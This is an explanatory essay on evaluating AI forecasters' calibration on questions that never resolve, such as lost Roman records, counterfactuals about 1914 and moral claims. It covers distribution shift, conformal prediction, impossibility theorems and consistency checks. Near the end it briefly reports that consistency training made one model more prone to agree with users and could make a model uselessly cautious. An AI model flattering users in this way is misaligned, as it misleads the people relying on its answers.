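Suppose a model gives 70% to each of 200 claims about Roman towns whose records are lost. In one possible world, 140 of the claims are true, and the model is perfectly calibrated on them. In another, only 40 are true, and the model is 50 points too confident. The same inscriptions survive in both worlds, so historians write the same books, developers train the same model on them, and the model does equally well on every question that anyone can check.

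The second premise is true by definition. Someone could reject the first by defining calibration as agreement with a jury, but then the test would only check forecasts about juries.

The third step is easier to dispute because it assumes that nothing connects the missing answers to the ones we have. If we knew that claims about lost towns were true as often as similar claims about recorded towns, we could rule out the world with only 40 true claims.

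The moral question needs a different version of the argument. If it is wrong to kill an animal painlessly for food, most moral realists would say it is wrong in every world where the animals and the killing are the same, so two worlds can't differ only in whether it is wrong. But more of the model's 70% claims may be true under one moral theory than under another, and a tester can't determine by observation which theory to use.

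Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this argument for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Their tester knows all the questions and answers in one set, but only the questions in a second set. Without assumptions about the model, the tester can work out its accuracy on the second set only if other assumptions determine how likely each answer is for each kind of question there. So anyone who could work out the accuracy of any model on unanswered questions could also work out the best answers to them.

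Checking calibration requires slightly less. To check the 70% forecasts, a tester needs only the overall share that are true, not the share for each kind of question. But the overall share is unavailable for questions that never resolve.

The earlier example of an internal signal shows how two worlds can look alike. The model had learned to say 80% when the signal appeared and 20% when it didn't, which was right when half the claims were true. Now suppose the signal appears for 32% of a new set of claims that nobody can check. This has at least two possible explanations:

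- Fewer claims are true. If the signal still appears for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, but only a fifth of the claims are true, it will appear for 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. The model's calibration error is then 0.19, as before.
- The mix of claims has changed. The new set has fewer claims of the kind that produce the signal, but 80% of claims with the signal are still true, as are 20% of those without it. The model is perfectly calibrated.

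Researchers call the first kind of change label shift and the second covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and show that any method that finds the right error rate under one kind of change gets it wrong under the other.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) shows that a tester who assumes label shift can estimate calibration error without any new answers. If b is the share of true claims, the signal should appear for 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) of all claims. Setting this equal to 0.32 gives b = 0.2, which implies a calibration error of 0.19. But if the mix of claims had changed instead, the tester would report the same error for a perfectly calibrated model.

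### How far could the missing answers move the result?

Often some claims in a collection resolve and others don't. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 1,000 claims, 800 of them resolve, and 560 of those are true. The model is perfectly calibrated on the resolved claims. But anywhere from 0 to 100% of the 200 unresolved claims could be true, so the share of true claims in the whole collection could be anywhere from 56% (560 of 1,000) to 76% (760 of 1,000).

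In general, if a share r of the claims resolves and a share s of those is true, the true share of the whole collection lies between

rs and rs + (1 − r).

The gap between these bounds is 1 − r, the share of claims that didn't resolve. Collecting more claims of the same kind doesn't narrow it. With a million claims, of which 800,000 resolve and 560,000 of those are true, the bounds are still 56% and 76%.

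The bounds of 56% and 76% are close to the model's stated 70% only because 800 of the claims resolved. Among the 200 that didn't, the share that are true could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The same bounds apply to claims about what would have happened in 1914, because none of them resolve and r is zero.

An assumption can narrow the range. If the true share among unresolved claims is within 10 points of the share among resolved ones, it lies between 60% and 80%, and the share for the whole collection lies between 68% and 72%. But the 60% to 80% range for the unresolved claims only restates the assumption.

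### Truth can affect what resolves

Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims resolve, and 70% of those are true. If the 800 were chosen at random, about 70% of the other 200 would also be true. But whether a claim resolves is usually related to whether it is true.

Claims that something exists are an extreme case. Aristotle is thought to have written a book on comedy, now lost. The claim that a copy survives will resolve as true if a scholar finds one, but another century of fruitless searching would not resolve it as false. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims about lost books, 300 are true, and scholars find 100 of the books. Every resolved claim is true, so a model trained on them would learn to assign such claims a probability near 100%. Only 200 of the remaining 900 are true, or about 22%. If the claims were instead that no copy survives, they could resolve only as false, and the model would learn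 to assign them a probability near 0%.

Even a modest difference in how often true and false claims resolve can matter a lot. Every row of this table fits the same observed result, in which 800 of 1,000 claims resolved and 560 of those were true.

| Share of true claims that resolve | Share of false claims that resolve | Share true among the unresolved 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 88% | 66% | 38% |
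| 74% | 99% | 98% |

To find out which row is right, a tester would need to know how many of the unresolved claims are true.

Forecasting sites get around the problem of existence claims by setting a deadline. For example, "Will a scholar announce the discovery of Aristotle's book on comedy by the end of 2030?" resolves as "no" if nobody does. But a model could be well calibrated on questions about discoveries without being calibrated on whether such books survive.

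Even when a question has a deadline, it can be hard to establish that the answer is no. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them by searching the web. They point out that everyone would hear about an American attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the US Treasury didn't add at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists. The system's main resolving agents got that question wrong because they relied on finding nothing in a search.

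Some answers are missing for reasons that have little to do with what they would have been. When a human expert checked 100 of the system's questions, three had no valid answer, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Losing answers this way probably does little to bias the rest. Fire and damp may also have destroyed Roman records regardless of their contents, but large cities kept more records to begin with, so the surviving ones may still give a misleading picture of the towns whose records were lost.

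### Questions that take ten minutes to settle

Developers and testers add a second layer of selection when they choose their questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and kept 1,499 after filtering, about 11%. Each question they kept needed top ratings for both quality and clarity, and an agent had to judge that a similar agent would have more than a 95% chance of resolving it. The instructions also said that a person should be able to settle the question within about ten minutes. The filters removed duplicates and dull questions too, so unclear resolution accounts for only part of the cut.

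They built this set to test models, but training sets go through similar filters, including the one Chandak and colleagues made from news articles. Igoe and colleagues left out biological hypotheses whose measurements were dominated by technical faults. Each filter makes the questions less like those that never resolve.

Some questions are kept only because an agent rewrites them. An example in one of the prompts replaces a question about whether China and Taiwan will go to war with one about whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is easier to define than "war". A model trained on the new question practices forecasting missile attacks but not judging what counts as a war.

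The filtered questions also have their own base rate. About 29% resolved as "yes", partly because large institutions rarely act on their announcements within three months. The five model combinations tested gave "yes" an average probability of 37% to 42%, so training on these questions would probably teach a model to give "yes" a lower probability. That would be useful for questions about bureaucracies and deadlines. Applied to 1914, it would make the model less confident that war would have broken out or that peace would have held, depending on which one the question asked about.

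### Borrowing answers from similar questions

The inference to unresolved questions would work if similar questions had the same chance of being true whether or not they resolve, and if the resolved questions included enough of every kind found among the unresolved ones. A tester could then reweight the resolved answers to match the unresolved questions.

Suppose the 1,000 claims assigned a 70% probability are about ancient populations, and the mix of cities and small towns differs between resolved and unresolved claims.

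| | Cities | Small towns |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved claims | 600 | 200 |
| Resolved claims that are true | 480 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| Unresolved claims | 50 | 150 |
| Weight of each resolved claim | 1/3 | 3 |

Cities make up 75% of the resolved claims but only 25% of the unresolved ones, so each resolved claim about a city gets a weight of 25/75, or 1/3. Each claim about a town gets 75/25, or 3. The weighted share of true claims is

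(480 × 1/3 + 80 × 3) / (600 × 1/3 + 200 × 3) = 400/800 = 50%.

If claims about cities and towns are true equally often in both sets, the model's 70% estimate is right for the resolved claims but 20 points too high for the unresolved ones.

The general formula follows from multiplying and dividing by the same number. Let p(x) be the share of resolved questions that are of kind x, q(x) the share of unresolved questions of that kind, and L(x) the average penalty for the model's forecasts on them, such as the Brier penalty. The average penalty on the unresolved questions is then

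Σ q(x)L(x) = Σ p(x) × w(x) × L(x), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

A tester can calculate the right-hand side from the answers to resolved questions if L(x) is the same in both sets. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves the same equality for the loss used to fit a calibration correction, so a developer could adjust a model's probabilities for questions without answers.

Reweighting reduces the effective number of cases, for which a common formula is (Σw)²/Σw². Here the 800 resolved claims are only as informative as about 343 claims drawn from the right mix, because most of the weight falls on the 200 about small towns.

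### What weighted conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses the same weights to get a guarantee. Conformal prediction puts a range around a forecast. In its simplest version, a tester has a finished model predict quantities with known answers, records how far off each prediction was, and finds a distance large enough to cover 90% of the misses. If the next case comes from the same source, its true value will be within that distance of the prediction at least 90% of the time. This works even for a bad model, but the ranges will be wide.

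When the mix of new cases differs from the mix of past ones, Tibshirani and colleagues count each past miss in proportion to its weight w(x). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time on similar cases, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from the data.

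The guarantee holds only if the relation between case and answer stays the same, every kind of new case could also have appeared among the old ones, and the tester knows the weights. The experiment met the first condition automatically, because the researchers created the new mix by resampling from a single set of measurements. It therefore shows that the correction works when the relation stays the same, but not whether it does so for lost history.

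The 90% is also an average over cases. Ranges could contain the true value 95% of the time for cities but 75% of the time for small towns. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method guaranteeing 90% for practically every individual case, whatever the data are like, would have to give infinitely wide ranges. So even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would apply to a large set of historical questions as a whole, not to the one about Rome.

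### When nothing similar has resolved

No claim about what would have happened in Europe in 1914 without the assassination has ever resolved, so p(x) is zero for that kind of question, and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. The same is true of contested moral claims.

Estimated weights have the same problem. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) and Tibshirani and colleagues both train a second model to tell the two sets of cases apart. A case's weight is proportional to c/(1 − c), where c is the probability this model gives that the case belongs to the new set. In the wing experiment, one version sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped c at 0.99. A language model could recognise nearly every counterfactual question by the words "would have", so c would be close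 to 1 for almost all of them.

Weighted conformal prediction gives a sensible result when a new case is unlike those with known answers. It assigns a weight to the new case as well as the known ones, and treats the new case's error as infinite because its size is unknown. If the new case carries more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% range becomes infinite. For the population of a city unlike any with surviving records, the range would include every possible number.

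A tester could restore the overlap by describing questions less precisely. The Sarajevo question could be described as "a difficult question about European history on which experts disagree", and many such questions have resolved. But it is much harder to believe that all the questions fitting such a broad description have the same chance of being true. Adding detail makes that assumption more plausible but leaves fewer resolved questions that fit. For the Sarajevo question, there may be no description that is detailed enough to make the assumption plausible and still fits any resolved questions.

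### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies how much a learner can achieve with answers from one set of cases and only the questions from another. One of its examples is like a street where every claim about an odd-numbered house is false and every claim about an even-numbered house is true. The learner sees answers only for the odd houses, and considers only rules that label claims true up to some point on the street and false after it. The best such rule for the odd houses labels every claim false, which is wrong for nearly every even house.

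The odd and even houses are spread along the street in almost the same way, so the two sets look alike to the learner. A single rule, "even houses are true", is correct for both, so the relation between question and answer also stays the same, yet the learner fails almost completely. Similarly, all the claims about lost books that resolved were true, and most of the others are false, though their wording is the same.

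They proved that this problem is general. Even if the relation stays the same, similarity between the two sets of questions is not enough for any learning method to guarantee success. The existence of a simple rule that works well on both sets is not enough either, because the learner may have no way to find it.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner can miss the right rule because two rules fit all the answers in the old set but disagree about the new one. No amount of further data of either kind can decide between them. On resolved questions, for example, the claims that historians find plausible may nearly always be the ones that documents support. A model could learn to trust either historians or documents and score equally well. On the Sarajevo question, historians have plenty of opinions but no document can show what would have happened, so the two rules could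 give very different probabilities.

Reweighting can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other. In the example of ancient populations, the reweighted correction lowered 70% to 50%. If claims about unrecorded towns were true 67% of the time instead of 40%, about 70% of the unresolved claims would be true, and the corrected forecast would be about 20 points too low when the original was accurate.

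Stronger assumptions don't always help in practice. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, their 2012 paper, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible questions grows. They also found cases where many unanswered questions from the new set reduce the number of answers needed from the old one.

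Some methods return a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Suppose the set must contain the right answer 90% of the time for true claims and 90% of the time for false ones. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without answers to the new questions, a method can't be both reliable and informative unless it assumes something about how those questions and their answers are related. Otherwise it has to include extra answers that are needed under one possible relationship but useless under another, so the safe reply to a yes/no claim is "true or false".

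These theorems rule out guarantees, but they don't show that transfer fails. They also concern errors and prediction sets, not calibration. Ben-David and colleagues say that adapting to new kinds of cases clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines. A model's calibration might carry over to lost history, but any argument that it does has to rely on an assumption about how lost history resembles recorded history.

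### Guaranteed calibration needs feedback

A theorem in Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) seems to avoid all these assumptions. It shows that a forecaster can be sure of becoming calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does, even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the weather.

The forecaster has to choose her forecasts partly at random. If they were predictable, the opponent could make it rain exactly when she put the chance of rain below 50%. It would rain every day she said 30% and never on a day she said 60%, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. If she chooses partly at random, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing what she will say.

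In a simple version of the method, she keeps a running tally for each probability she might state. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when she said 50%. She picks one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that her overall record isn't expected to get worse whether or not it rains. Over time, the gaps between the probabilities she states and how often it rains on those days shrink towards the spacing between the probabilities she uses, which she can make as small as she likes.

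A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about weather. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day, and a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated without noticing the pattern.

Like Dawid's theorem about coherent forecasters, this one depends on learning the outcomes. The forecaster's calibration comes entirely from her tally, and a claim with no answer adds nothing to it. If she learns the outcome on 800 days out of 1,000, the guarantee covers those 800, and the opponent can do as he likes on the other 200. Similarly, a commercial forecasting system that readjusts its probabilities every month to match recent results could stay well calibrated for years because of those adjustments. Its record would then provide very little evidence about how it would do on a question that was never used to make them.

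### Could we extend the trend?

One might reply that resolvability is a matter of degree. We can settle some questions in seconds with an atlas, while others take an afternoon in an archive or a decade of waiting. If calibration gets worse at a steady rate as questions become harder to settle, perhaps we can extend the trend to questions that never resolve. Scientists often extrapolate like this, and Bosse and colleagues already use filters that rate how likely each question is to resolve, on a four-point scale from "very certainly yes" to "very certainly no".

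Suppose a researcher collects many claims at each step, all of which a model puts at 70%, and gets the following results. (The figures are invented.)

| Will it resolve? | Share that resolved | True among the resolved | Possible true share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very certainly yes | 97% | 70% | 68% to 71% |
| Probably yes | 70% | 67% | 47% to 77% |
| Probably no | 25% | 64% | 16% to 91% |
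| Very certainly no | 3% | 61% | 2% to 99% |

The third column falls by three points at each step, and extending that trend would give about 58% for claims that never resolve. But the column covers only claims that did resolve, and at the last step those are an unusual 3% of the total. The bounds in the last column also widen at each step, so the trend is least certain where the researcher most needs it. If true claims are easier to settle than false ones, the real decline could be much steeper than the table shows.

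Some methods use such a trend to predict accuracy on a new set of cases. They measure how much each set with known answers differs from the training set, fit a line relating that difference to accuracy, and apply the line to the new set. Garg and colleagues found that this can fail when the new set differs in an unfamiliar way. Their own method, which uses the model's confidence instead, predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods on a range of image and text collections. This suggests that changes in real data are often milder than the worst cases in the theorems. But all of those collections had answers, which were needed to measure how good the predictions were.

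How far the reply succeeds depends on why a question doesn't resolve. For lost history, cities fall on a roughly continuous scale, from full census records to a few inscriptions to nothing, and a trend along it is a reasonable basis for a guess. For events that are far off, the obvious scale is time. Sarajevo is much harder to place on a scale, because no amount of archival research would bring a historian closer to a record of what Europe would have done if the Archduke had returned safely. How easy people find moral questions doesn't provide such a scale, because the easy questions are those on which nearly everyone agrees, and agreement doesn't measure how close anyone has come to checking the answer.

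## Can miscalibration be detected without answers?

Some probabilities can't be right whatever the answers are, such as the earlier pair of 70% forecasts that Rome had more than 800,000 people and that it had 800,000 or fewer. Tests for such contradictions compare a model's probabilities with each other, or with those of a second model, so they work even on questions that never resolve. They can prove that a model is miscalibrated but not that it is calibrated, as the two worlds with the same records showed.

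### A bet the model is sure to lose

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for 1914 without the assassination:

- Austria-Hungary would have attacked Serbia anyway: 60%.
- A general war would have followed, given such an attack: 50%.
- Both: 40%.

The probability of both should equal the first probability times the second, which is 30%. A bettor can profit from the mismatch if the model buys and sells tickets at its own probabilities. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true, so at 60% it costs 60 cents. The table shows the bettor's profit in cents.

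| Trade | Attack and war | Attack, no war | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model a ticket on both for 40 cents | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Buys half a ticket on the attack for 30 cents | +20 | +20 | −30 |
| Buys a ticket on war for 50 cents, with a refund if there is no attack | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The bettor makes 10 cents in every column, so the two sides could settle the bets immediately, even though nobody will ever learn which column is right.

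*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a bettor can guarantee a profit exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the stated numbers. Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of stakes, which is 20 cents for the two 70% forecasts about Rome. If that profit is zero, the numbers are coherent, and no further test of the same numbers can find a contradiction.

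The tester has to know how the claims are logically related. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, "war would have broken out" and "war would not have broken out" can both be false, so giving each a probability of 40% isn't necessarily a mistake.

### When does incoherence prove miscalibration?

Suppose a model gives 70% to each of 1,000 claims and 50% to each of their denials. Exactly half of the 2,000 statements are true, because each pair contains one true statement. The model's average probability is 60%, so its calibration error is at least ten percentage points. A tester can show this without knowing which statements are true.

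If the errors run in both directions, though, they can cancel:

| Statements | Probability | Number | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 claims | 60% | 500 | 300 |
| Their denials | 50% | 500 | 200 |
| Other 500 claims | 40% | 500 | 200 |
| Their denials | 50% | 500 | 300 |

The model's probabilities for each pair add up to 110% or 90%, so every pair is incoherent. Yet the model is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the statements it puts at 60% are true, and the same holds at 50% and 40%. Incoherence therefore proves miscalibration only when the errors don't cancel within the groups being tested.

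### Do more consistent models forecast better?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned sure-loss bets into a practical test. They wrote ten rules that related forecasts should satisfy, used language models to generate questions for each rule, and put every question to the forecaster separately. Their score is the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payoffs. If the forecaster gives a claim probability p and its denial probability q, this is

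−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for forecasts of 89% and 1%. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but a logarithmic score penalises errors near certainty more heavily. The researchers counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of the pairs made from questions on forecasting sites.

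They then tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, using questions that had resolved. The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters built on 2024 models. A value near 1 means more inconsistent forecasters were reliably less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the 1914 bet | 0.92 | 0.71 |
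| Two claims both true | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Claim and denial | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second, statistical measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly with Brier scores over all ten checks, at 0.85 and 0.66. But some of this correlation may only reflect the models' general ability, since their error rates on college-level exam questions also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

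The conditional check is probably informative because it is hard to pass without some skill. Answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on denials, but fails the other three. On the news questions, those three were the most closely related to accuracy, by the measure used in the table.

These correlations could help a tester choose between two models, but they don't show how often events that either model gives a 70% chance happen. Paleka and colleagues also needed resolved questions to find the correlations. They suggest that the link may hold over longer periods, and released 3,000 consistency checks on questions running to 2028. Chandak and colleagues' news-trained model became slightly more consistent on these checks. Nobody can test whether the link holds for counterfactuals about 1914, because those never resolve.

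Newer results conflict on how consistent models have become. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes consistently. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found large contradictions in a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search. When it forecast both a statement and its negation, the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. They put each question to the model separately, which may make consistency harder than when the model sees all the options together.

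### Which forecast should change?

A contradiction between two forecasts doesn't show which one is wrong. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. But winning by at least 5% can't be more likely than winning by at least 1%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both.

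If the right probabilities were 50% and 40%, this repair would improve both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the repair would make the first forecast worse, because it was already right, but the total squared error would still fall from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving to the nearest consistent set of forecasts always reduces the total, because the consistent sets form a region without dents or holes, and the move brings the forecasts closer to every point in that region. But someone who cares about only one of the questions may end up with a worse forecast.

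In practice, this repair improved the GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score by only 2.8% on the original questions. A language model with no special training, when asked to reconcile the forecasts, also made them fully consistent, but its Brier score was 4.0% worse. Paleka and colleagues had earlier repaired a forecaster using one or two of their checks. It became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably improve on the others or in accuracy.

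Yuan and colleagues did better by training a model to read the forecaster's reasoning on several related questions and revise all the forecasts. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and cut different kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the accuracy gain shrank to 2.7%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from evidence that the forecaster had found for one question but not used for another. A model could combine evidence about 1914 in the same way. However, about a third of the training objective rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, and the Sarajevo question has no answer to train on.

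### Two models that can't both be calibrated

A tester can also look for contradictions between models. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one model assigns 10% to half of a set of cases and 70% to the other half, for an average of 40%, while another model assigns 50% to every case. The first model is calibrated only if 40% of the cases are true, and the second only if 50% are, so at least one of them must be miscalibrated, whatever the answers turn out to be.

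Kong and colleagues call two models mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of answers would make both calibrated. They assume that one model, the reference, is calibrated, and ask whether a developer can use it to improve the other without any answers.

Their theorem shows that this is possible exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. In that case, a single adjustment to the first model's probabilities lowers its expected penalty under every pattern of answers that would make the reference calibrated. This works for the Brier score and, under mild conditions, for other strictly proper scores. The method, projection, replaces the model's probabilities with the nearest ones that could be calibrated alongside the reference. Changing 40% and 50% to 45% and 45% is the same kind of repair.

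In the example, projection adds ten points to each forecast, turning 10% and 70% into 20% and 80%, which average 50%. If b is the share of cases that are true, the Brier score improves by

0.2(b − 0.4) − 0.01.

When b is 50%, as the reference implies, the improvement is 0.01 regardless of how the true cases are divided between the two halves.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with three families of language models. In each family, the reference was the base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't had post-training. They wanted to improve the post-trained version, which usually answers more questions correctly but is more overconfident. The table shows expected calibration errors on two sets of questions.

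| Questions | Models | Post-trained | After projection | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | Qwen3-8B | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.021 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Qwen3-8B | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.135 |

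The error fell by more than 40% in every case, and accuracy barely changed. The improvement was smallest for LLaMA on the exam questions, partly because its base model gave many answers low confidence and so provided less useful information.

### Is the reference calibrated on the new questions?

Computing the correction requires no answers, but relying on it requires a reason to trust the reference. In the example, if 40% of the cases are true instead of 50%, the original model may have been perfectly calibrated, and the correction makes its Brier score worse by 0.01. If only 20% are true, the score gets worse by 0.05. The correction improves the score only if more than 45% of the cases are true.

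Nobody has such a figure for lost history. A developer who assumes that a base model is calibrated on claims about Roman towns is assuming that its calibration transfers to them from questions with known answers. This is the same assumption about a different model, and it is no easier to check.

Kong and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for an imperfect reference. The improvement is at least A − B√ε, where A is the guaranteed gain with a perfect reference, B depends on how much the correction changes the forecasts, and ε measures the reference's calibration error. But calculating ε requires answers. The researchers had answers in their experiments, so they could confirm that the base models were better calibrated. They recommend using the method only when prior knowledge or a small set of answers supports the choice of reference.

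A related method shows how much a reference's quality can vary. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds a post-trained model's answer to its base model and uses the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence in that answer. Across five sets of questions and three model families, this lowered calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that don't need the correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

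| Questions | Calibration error, own confidence | Calibration error, borrowed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 |

Borrowing confidence helped on every set. But the base model's confidence was off by about 3 points on TriviaQA, 25 on Natural Questions and 30 on SQuAD, so a developer who had checked it only on TriviaQA might have expected much smaller errors on the other two. All of these are factual questions with known answers, much closer to trivia than the Sarajevo question is.

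Tan and colleagues also trained a version that needs less compute, which estimates the base model's confidence from the post-trained model's hidden states. On average, its calibration error on a set of questions was the same whether they trained it on that set or a different one. Temperature scaling did about nine points worse when trained on a different set. The ability to imitate the base model carried over to new questions, but even a perfect imitation will be badly calibrated on questions where the base model is.

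A base model has learned to predict text, which is another reason to doubt its answer about whether war would have come without the assassination at Sarajevo. Its probability for "yes" may be a good estimate of how often people who write about 1914 say that war would have come anyway, but those people could be wrong.

### Consistent and wrong about every town

Suppose a historian's records give the number of houses in each of 200 Roman towns but not the number of people. A model is nearly certain that the average house held about eight people, when it held about four. The model derives all its probabilities from that belief. For every town, it gives a 95% chance that more than 4,000 people lived there, a 90% chance of more than 5,000, and a 10% chance of 5,000 or fewer. None of the towns had more than 4,000.

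The model passes every consistency check even though its 90% forecasts are all wrong. Its probabilities for each claim and its denial add up to 100%, and exceeding the higher threshold is never more likely than exceeding the lower one. Its probability of more than 5,000 people, given more than 4,000, is 90/95, as it should be. No bettor can guarantee a profit by betting against its probabilities.

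Comparing the model with a second one might not reveal miscalibration. If both learned from the same books that Roman houses held eight people, they would give similar probabilities. They would be mutually calibrated because both would be right in a world where the books were correct, even if the books were wrong about Rome.

The same is possible for moral claims. One model could consistently give high probabilities to claims that killing animals is wrong, and another could consistently give them low ones. Both would pass consistency checks. A model might fail them if it gave a high probability to the claim that killing a pig is wrong and a low one to the same claim about an equally intelligent dog, but couldn't identify a relevant difference.

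### What training for consistency could improve

A developer could use any of these tests as a training signal. Andrews suggests penalising a model by the profit a bettor could guarantee against it. The developer doesn't need to know the answers, so she can generate as many sets of related questions as she likes. Pres and colleagues argue more generally for training models on how their answers to different questions fit together.

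This could stop a model from giving different probabilities when someone rewords the Sarajevo question. It could also let evidence about resolvable claims constrain the model's probabilities for some unresolvable ones. Suppose a model gives a well-calibrated 30% to the claim that Austria-Hungary had decided to attack Serbia before the assassination, which documents might settle. Consistency then requires it to give at most 30% to the claim that Austria-Hungary had already decided and war would have broken out anyway.

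But the probability of war itself is still largely free. By the rules of probability, it must equal

0.3 × (chance of war if the decision had been made) + 0.7 × (chance of war if it hadn't).

A model that sets those chances at 90% and 20% must give war a 41% probability, and one that sets them at 50% and 60% must give it 57%. Both models are consistent, and both can be calibrated about the documents. The hard judgement about 1914 is choosing the two conditional probabilities, which training for consistency doesn't change as long as they fit the model's other answers.

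Pres and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might satisfy the rule by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless, like those of a forecaster who always says 50%. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with other objectives. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training strengthened a model's tendency to agree with users. They acknowledge that training for calibration itself requires correct answers from outside the model.

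Even successful training could make errors harder for readers to notice. A reader who sees 70% for a claim and 70% for its denial knows not to trust either number. If training changes these to 90% and 10%, the reader no longer sees a contradiction, even if the claim is false.

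## Can other judgements stand in for the missing answer?

Consistency checks can't show which of two consistent models is closer to the truth about 1914, so a tester needs an outside standard to compare them with. For a question that never resolves, the usual substitute is someone else's judgement, such as an expert's rating, a crowd's forecast or a market price. A developer can use this stand-in label to score or train a model, just as she would a known answer.

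If a question never resolves, nobody can reward the people who label it for being right. Several schemes instead pay them according to how their answers relate to other people's, with rules meant to make honest, careful work the most profitable.

### Predicting the other team

Suppose a government wants to know whether requiring masks would save lives in an epidemic. It could ask forecasters how many people will die with a mandate and how many without one, then score the forecast that matches the policy it chose. But governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster might expect more deaths with a mandate even if she thinks mandates save lives. The government wants to know what would happen if a mandate began immediately and nothing else changed, and nobody can observe the same year both with and without a mandate.

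*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts on questions that never resolve. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in. A forecaster knows little about the other team except that its members forecast well, so her best prediction of their median should be her own careful estimate of the answer.

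The teams could also agree without doing any work. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three give the same number and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of these numbers, including 0, is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

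Karger and colleagues make a few assumptions to rule out the two equilibria that involve less effort. Anna always does the serious work, and the others know that someone in the group does. The prize is large enough to be worth the effort, and everyone believes that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie have to answer 500 million to win.

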